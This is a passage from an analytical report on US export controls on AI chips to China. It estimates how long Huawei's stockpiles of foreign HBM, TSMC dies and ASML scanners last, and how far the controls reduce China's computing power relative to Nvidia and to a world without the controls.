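However, keeping stocks throughout a scale-free network raised its total costs to more than nine times their previous level when failures were rare and short. Most of the stock went unused because random failures did little harm to these networks even without it.

Stocks did better than rerouting in the model, even though it assumed that a firm's suppliers all sell interchangeable goods, which favours rerouting. But the failures were random and brief, and every firm recovered. An export control can last for years, and a week's stock covers only a fifth of a five-week closure. Ledwoch and colleagues also cite earlier research that found rerouting cheaper than stocks for rare, long disruptions. Their result is good evidence that stocks matter most at the start of a cut, but it does not show whether stocks or rerouting matters more in the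 third year of a ban.

### Huawei's memory and processor dies

Patel and colleagues estimate that 13 million stacks of foreign HBM reached China, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Each Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so this is enough for about 1.6 million chips, or two years' production at 800,000 a year. Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. Each 910C uses two dies, so these were enough for about 1.45 million chips, or 22 months' production at the same rate.

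The estimate for memory is too long, because Huawei didn't receive all of the memory and some chips failed during packaging. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks and that 80% of its packages worked, which would make the stock enough for only about 1.04 million 910Cs, or 16 months at the same rate. Some of the memory also went into the older 910B, which needs half as much. The table follows Epoch AI's calculation to the start of 2026.

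| | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Stored in China by the end of 2024 | 13 million |
| Huawei's share | 10.4 million |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, including failed packages | 7.6 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks were enough for 280,000 working 910Cs, or less than six months' production at about 600,000 a year. Smuggling probably made the stock last longer. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei used smuggled memory for some of its 910Cs in 2025, which would have left enough of the stock for 430,000 chips, or almost nine months' production. It calls its estimate of smuggling highly speculative.

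In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign memory by the end of that year and of TSMC dies by about June 2026. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei used much of both stocks in 2025 and would use up the rest by the end of 2026.

News from the second half of 2026 suggests that memory is now in very short supply. In September, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its new Ascend 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier (China Economic Review, *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits*, 2026). In November, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reported that Huawei was telling some customers to find their own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Later that month, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. This last report is hard to reconcile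 with Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese HBM would be enough for 240,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026.

These reports do not show exactly when the stockpile ran out. Most of the stored memory was HBM2E, an older type that doesn't fit the 950DT, so the 950DT's price could have risen even if Huawei still had millions of HBM2E stacks. Huawei has to keep making the 910C to use those stacks, which means a stockpile can lose value before it runs out.

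### Parts, chips and machines

The delay formula applies to inputs that production uses up, such as memory stacks and processor dies. Finished chips and chipmaking machines last longer, in different ways.

A finished chip keeps working after a ban, but CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) points out that chips degrade, overheat or become obsolete and need replacing every few years. Even if they never failed, their owner would fall behind others who keep adding chips. Suppose a country has 10% of the world's AI computing power when a ban cuts off its supply of chips. If the world's total doubles every year, the country's share falls to 1.25% in three years. Similarly, when Huawei uses up its last stack of foreign memory, its customers keep the chips they have but can't add to them at the same rate.

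A chipmaking machine produces more dies every year it runs. If a company stores memory for 100,000 chips before a ban, it can make 100,000 chips with that memory. If it buys machines that can make the dies for 100,000 chips a year and runs them for ten years, it can make the dies for a million chips.

China's imports of chipmaking equipment grew almost fivefold, from $10.7 billion in 2016 to about $51.1 billion in 2025, according to figures from the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator in an NBC News story that the blog intuitivefred888 (2026) reposted. The United States and its allies introduced most of their controls during that period. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei bought almost no such equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest customer.

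Not all of these imports were stockpiling. The figures cover equipment for every kind of chip, and demand for chips grew everywhere. Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects the construction of new Chinese factories to support demand in 2027 and beyond. But a machine put to work at once can protect a factory from a later ban as well as one in a warehouse can, as long as it keeps running.

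The most important machines for advanced chips are immersion scanners, the best type of DUV lithography machine. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by an anonymous engineer with thirty years in the industry, estimates that China has about 350 in operation, together worth more than $25 billion.

### Would the machines stop without servicing?

How long China's DUV machines keep running may depend on the MATCH Act's limits on servicing. McGuire (2025), a former official who worked on export controls, told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* that staff from allied companies were still on site at SMIC's and Huawei's factories, and argued that China probably couldn't keep the machines running without ASML's help. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the machines to be inoperable within a year. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that a sudden end to ASML's sales or servicing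 would also harm CXMT and YMTC, which make memory rather than AI processors.

ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers in China, and those engineers could keep doing the same work for the factories at higher pay. Spare parts are a bigger problem. The laser that produces a scanner's light wears out, and replacements usually come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. ChinaTalk says the bill is unclear about whether these firms could still deliver them. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to take over, and unauthorised makers already copy many parts for chipmaking machines. TrendForce, a market research firm, expects factories to stockpile parts and hire outside contractors, but thinks contractors would struggle to replace the original makers' software and settings.

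Graphien, writing under a pen name in *Lithography* (2024), writes that immersion scanners often run for months without maintenance and much longer before they need a new part, but that without parts each one eventually becomes an "idle boat anchor". That same year, van Gerven (2024), in *ASML faces more restrictions in China*, reported that the Netherlands was planning to let ASML's licences for servicing and spare parts expire at the end of 2024. McGuire's testimony a year later shows that much of the servicing continued. Chinese factories have therefore had more than two years' warning to stockpile parts.

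The disagreement greatly affects estimates of how much work the machines have left. If all 350 stop at an even pace over one year, they will do about 175 machine-years of work after servicing ends. If 35 stop each year, they will do about 1,750. One year looks too short for the whole fleet to stop, because local engineers can use stored parts and strip some machines to repair others. How much longer the fleet lasts depends mainly on how many parts the factories have.

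@lithos_graphein, apparently the same person as Graphien, now warns against a servicing ban for a different reason. If ASML leaves, the Chinese toolmaker Shanghai Aishengna could service the machines, copy them part by part and collect the data they produce. ASML uses this data to improve its designs, and even the factories that own the machines can't see it. On this view, the ban would give China what it most needs to build its own scanners.

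CNAS replies that Chinese engineers already learn from ASML's sales and servicing. The factories own the machines and could take one apart now, though they would risk losing ASML's support for it. Engineers who know what a lens looks like may still be unable to make one, as the nuclear cases suggested. The argument about data is stronger, but it rests on one anonymous engineer's judgement. Both predictions could be true, since the machines could print fewer chips while Chinese toolmakers still learn a great deal from them.

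Graphien's earlier article suggested a compromise. ASML could use a software update to make the restricted machines align successive patterns less precisely, so that they could still make older kinds of chips but not advanced ones. ASML would keep its service contracts and control of the machines, and could reverse the change later. This would work only if Chinese engineers couldn't undo the update.

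### When a delay defeats a control

A stock defeats a control if it lasts until a substitute is ready. If it doesn't, the buyer faces a shortage in between:

length of shortage = time until the substitute is ready − delay

A two-year stockpile covers the whole shortage if the substitute takes eighteen months to arrive, but only a fifth of it if the substitute takes ten years.

| Stock | How long it lasts | Substitute | Shortage |
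|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies | Until some time in 2026 | SMIC dies, expected in sufficient numbers by the end of 2025 | Little or none |
| Foreign HBM | Until some time in 2026 | Chinese HBM, scarce in 2026 and still limited in 2028 | Probably two years or more |
| Immersion scanners | A year to a decade or more after servicing ends | Chinese scanners, date disputed | Uncertain |

On the simple calculation, the first two stocks would have lasted about equally long, but their results were very different. While Huawei was using up its TSMC dies, SMIC learned to make enough dies of its own. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, more than Huawei had the memory to finish. The delay therefore kept the ban on TSMC's dies from limiting the number of chips Huawei could make. The ban still keeps Huawei from using TSMC's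 newer processes, which a stock of old dies can't replace.

The stockpile delayed the memory shortage but did not prevent it, because Chinese memory was not ready in time. CXMT is preparing to make HBM3E, a much newer type than the stockpiled memory, but just over 20% of its output is usable, according to ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026), citing Reuters. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* puts mass production in 2027 at the earliest.

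For lithography machines, it is disputed both when China's existing scanners would fail and when Chinese ones could replace them. According to McGuire, a factory with only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no better than a type first sold in 2004. Some forecasters expect Chinese immersion scanners by 2030, which @lithos_graphein considers far too early unless ASML abandons its machines. If the existing scanners failed within a year of a ban in 2027, China would face a shortage of at least two years even if Chinese scanners arrived in 2030. If they declined slowly over a decade, Chinese scanners could replace many of them as they wore out.

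A stockpile might slow the search for a substitute, as continued sales of foreign machines might, but this effect is probably small in China's case. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* finds that China wanted to stop depending on foreign chipmaking equipment long before the United States began using export controls more widely.

Whether a delay matters also depends on when a government wants the shortage. The HBM stock largely defeated a ban meant to limit Huawei's production in 2025, but it does little to protect production in 2027. If the first two years after a ban matter most, a two-year stock can defeat it even if no substitute is ever ready.

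## How far have the controls reduced China's supply of AI chips?

Huawei is forecast to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. To work out how much of that gap the export controls have caused, we also need to know what China would have had without them.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI bases its forecast on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Huawei is short of. It adds up the number of chips that each source of memory can support and gets 1.5 million Huawei chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's total is 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and its average chip would have about a seventh of the computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's share of computing power reaches only 6%.

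Half of the estimated 1.5 million chips come from a press report of Huawei's shipping plans rather than a separate estimate of its memory supply. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips, but both figures depend on Huawei's plans and are too high if it ships fewer chips than planned.

An earlier forecast used different production figures and reached a similar share. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, December 2025) assumed that Huawei would make a million chips in 2026 and estimated that their combined computing power would be less than 3% of Nvidia's. Doubling the number of chips raised the share only to about 4%.

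Forecasts of how many AI chips China would make have been much less reliable. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 that year. McGuire, who supports the controls, found no public estimate above 400,000 and used 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive assumption. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made about 800,000. The forecasters may have underestimated how many foreign parts Huawei had stockpiled. But Nvidia sold 4.5 million much more powerful chips in 2025, so this error changed Huawei's estimated share by only a few percentage points.

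### Where the memory comes from

The table divides Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 by source of memory. The third column gives computing power based on the chips' rated speeds, about 0.5 H100-equivalents for each version of the Ascend 950 and 0.77 for the older 910C. The rows don't add up exactly to the total because of rounding.

| Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory instead of HBM (950PR) | 750,000 | 380,000 |
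| Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 (910C) | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Chinese HBM (950DT) | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 (950DT) | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Substitutes for foreign HBM, namely ordinary memory and Chinese HBM, support two thirds of the chips but only about 57% of the computing power. Smuggling in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for 150,000 of the 910Cs. Counting those, smuggled memory accounts for 230,000 chips, or 15%. The original stockpile accounts for the other 280,000, or 19%, a contribution Huawei can't repeat once the stock runs out.

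These shares cover only memory. A chip with Chinese memory still needs logic dies, which are either made on SMIC's older lithography machines or taken from Huawei's remaining stock of TSMC dies. Nearly every Ascend chip therefore depends on at least one other way around the controls.

The smuggling figure is the weakest because Epoch AI derives it from unusually high sales at two distributors of Samsung products, assuming the excess was smuggled memory sold at $15 per gigabyte.

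The estimate for Chinese HBM depends heavily on two assumptions about timing. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches the HBM wafer rates SemiAnalysis forecasts for each year only at the end of that year, and that it takes five months to get from starting a wafer to finishing a chip. Both assumptions are reasonable for a factory that is still expanding, but together they cut the estimate by three quarters. Without them, Chinese HBM would be enough for almost a million chips, and Huawei's computing power would rise to about 5% of Nvidia's.

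More recent news suggests that the lower number is closer to the truth, or even too high. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported on 28 October that CXMT expected to begin limited production of HBM3E within two months. Between 20% and 30% of its output is usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3, but that is still good enough for the 950DT.

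With a five-month lag, HBM3E that CXMT starts making in December can't be in finished chips before 2027. Any Chinese HBM in this year's 950DTs must therefore be an older type or come from the smaller maker XMC. Huawei already ships HBM under its own name, but Downing reports that the company hasn't said who makes it. If none of the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM appears in 2026, Huawei's output falls to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's.

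### A bottleneck that moves

Foundry capacity was probably Huawei's main limit after it lost access to TSMC in 2020. Huawei later evaded that ban by buying about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo, and SMIC produced more dies. By 2026, memory was the limit, as Patel and colleagues had expected.

To estimate future output, Epoch AI compares Nvidia with a hypothetical Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM. It multiplies the ratio of the two companies' usable HBM by the ratio of the computing power they get from each gigabyte, which gives the ratio of their total computing power.

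| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

In 2026, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounts for most of the gap in computing power between Huawei and Nvidia. By 2028, the memory shortage and the weakness of Huawei's chips are almost equally important. If Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia that year, it would still produce only about a ninth as much computing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in arithmetic per chip to grow from about 7 times now, based on chip specifications, to 17.5 times in 2027.

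Memory would still limit the number of chips Huawei can make in 2028, so an extra gigabyte would add computing power, though much less than it would for Nvidia. Huawei could put more logic on each chip for the same amount of memory, but then SMIC's output of dies might become the limit. Epoch AI's figures for 2028 assume that neither dies nor packaging runs short first. If either does, Huawei will produce less than those figures.

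The ban on HBM limits how many chips Huawei can make, while the ban on EUV machines limits how powerful each chip can be. As Chinese memory becomes more plentiful, the HBM ban has less effect and the EUV ban has more.

Epoch AI also tested whether smuggling could close the gap, supposing that in 2028 Huawei smuggles ten times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers supply to it. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, and Reuters' sources say HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price.

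Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale implausible. But 11 million H100-equivalents is almost half of what Nvidia will produce in 2026. A result of 11% might count as a success if the aim is to keep China well behind the United States, but it could be a failure if the aim is to keep China below a fixed amount of computing power, such as the amount needed for a dangerous application.

The gap with Nvidia is smaller in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic speed. The output that Chinese HBM can support is 1.4% of Nvidia's by bandwidth in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, compared with about 0.5% and 1% by arithmetic speed. Bandwidth is the better measure for generating answers, so Huawei is somewhat less far behind in running AI models than the H100-equivalent figures suggest.

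### How much computing power does China have?

Huawei's output is only part of China's supply. ChinaTalk added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented by about the end of 2025. Its estimates are ranges meant to contain the true value with 90% confidence.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
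| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

By this estimate, Chinese chips provide less than a third of the total, and many of these chips contain dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung. Rented chips are the largest category and among the hardest to count. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, although some companies have already trained models abroad.

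A ChinaTalk colleague independently made an estimate from the opposite direction, starting with the work China's AI systems do. Uses such as chatbots, business software, video generation and surveillance would keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so China needs about 431,000 for this work. Another 128,000 for training bring the minimum to about 558,000. The estimate then assumes only 20% of the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, because the rest are in transit, in reserve or idle between jobs. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents acquired.

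The two totals agree almost exactly, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the second depends on the percentage of chips that were working, which nobody outside the companies knows. The second method would give 5.6 million if 10% were working and 1.9 million if 30% were. It does make a total far below half a million unlikely, since China could not run its existing services with so few chips.

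Estimates of the computing power inside China are closer together. ChinaTalk puts it at about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, excluding rented chips. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of the total, which implies a total of about 2 million. In a newer analysis of customs records, Epoch AI finds that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese chips, and 72% in the United States.

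The estimates disagree mainly about rented chips. ChinaTalk estimates that they add about 56% to what China has at home, and King puts the figure at 60%, but Grunewald's estimate implies a third at most. With 2 million H100-equivalents at home, the difference between a third and 60% is more than half a million H100-equivalents, or well over half of Huawei's expected output for 2026.

A total also doesn't show how the chips are spread across data centres. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI.

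### Rising sales and capable models

Some evidence seems to suggest the controls have failed. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow at least 60% in 2026, from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have placed orders, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has collapsed.

A rising market share is weak evidence of growing supply, however, because the controls remove competitors. Suppose Chinese companies buy 80 chips from Nvidia and 20 equally powerful ones from Huawei. If a ban stops Nvidia's sales and Huawei doubles its output to 40, Huawei's share rises from 20% to 100%, but China gets 60% fewer chips.

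Huawei's revenue is better evidence, since it reflects a real increase in production. But the price rises of September 2026 suggest that Chinese designers could sell more chips than they can make. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) adds that Cambricon's sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened.

Chinese companies continue to release capable AI models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how they adapted by using chips that complied with the export rules, designing models that need less computing power and improving their software. It also finds that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain.

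A country with a severe chip shortage can still train good models, because training one takes only a small part of its chips. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s to train V3, released in December 2024, which is about 2,000 chips running for 58 days. According to McGuire, the computing power needed for a leading model has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that pace, a similarly leading model two years later would need about 35,000 such chips for the same time, a little over 1% of ChinaTalk's total.

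A shortage would do more to limit how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve. McGuire reports that DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint.

The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024) makes a broader criticism. It argues that American policymakers adopted the idea of chokepoints without defining or testing it, and that technological leads in chipmaking rarely last because there is more than one way to reach the same goal. A Chinese state fund raised roughly $20 billion for the chip industry in 2014 and another $32 billion in 2019, with unimpressive results. The paper argues that the controls brought Chinese suppliers customers, which these subsidies had failed to do.

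The results so far are mixed. Huawei has replaced Qualcomm's chips in its phones, one of the examples in the Stimson Center's article, and SMIC now makes large numbers of AI dies. But nearly three years after the article appeared, Chinese HBM is still scarce. The Stimson Center also accepted that the controls might give the United States a temporary advantage, and its main prediction concerns later years, so a large Chinese shortage in 2026 does not refute the article.

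Epoch AI's rough scenario for 2030 suggests how far that prediction could come true. It assumes that by the end of that year China devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, at least thirteen times its 2026 output, but only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

### What would China have had without the controls?

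The effect of the controls is the difference between the supply China has and the supply it would have had without them. Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's does not measure this difference, and the ratio can fall even when China's supply rises. If Nvidia could sell freely in China, Huawei might sell fewer chips and its output might fall below 4% of Nvidia's, but China would have more computing power because its companies would be buying from Nvidia.

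Some of the gap would exist even without the controls. Nvidia's chips and software were ahead before the controls began, and American cloud companies spend about seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones. But without the controls, Huawei could have used TSMC's best processes and bought Korean memory, so its chips would probably be better.

Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls, according to McGuire. The same share of its 2026 output would be 4.6 to 5.8 million H100-equivalents. That may overstate what China would buy without the controls, because American demand has grown so much since. If Chinese companies instead bought in proportion to their current spending on data centres, they would get about an eighth of Nvidia's output, or 2.9 million. This may be too low, since McGuire argues that they spend so little mainly because they can't get enough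 chips.

These figures allow a rough comparison with what China can get under the controls. Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power of Chinese AI chips, so its 880,000 H100-equivalents imply about 1.1 million from all Chinese designers. If smuggling continues at its 2025 rate of about 480,000 a year, the total is about 1.6 million. On these assumptions, the controls reduce the supply of new AI chips inside China in 2026 by between 45% and just over 70%.

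This range is only an illustration. It leaves out the weaker chips that Nvidia still sells in China and the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and counting them would make the loss smaller. It also leaves out any Chinese chips that would have been made without the controls, and counting those would make the loss larger. Beijing might have limited imports from Nvidia even without the controls, to protect Huawei.

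The effect of a single rule is easier to imagine. In McGuire's scenario, Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in 2026. These would provide about 3 million H100-equivalents, more than three times Huawei's expected output. But the scenario assumes that Nvidia could make the chips and that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy them.

Adding up the effects of separate rules would not give their combined effect either, because a chip needs all its inputs. Suppose Huawei has enough memory for 500,000 chips and enough dies for a million, and without the controls could get enough of both for three million. Lifting the memory controls alone would add 500,000 chips, and lifting the die controls alone would add none. Lifting both would add 2.5 million, five times the sum of the separate effects.
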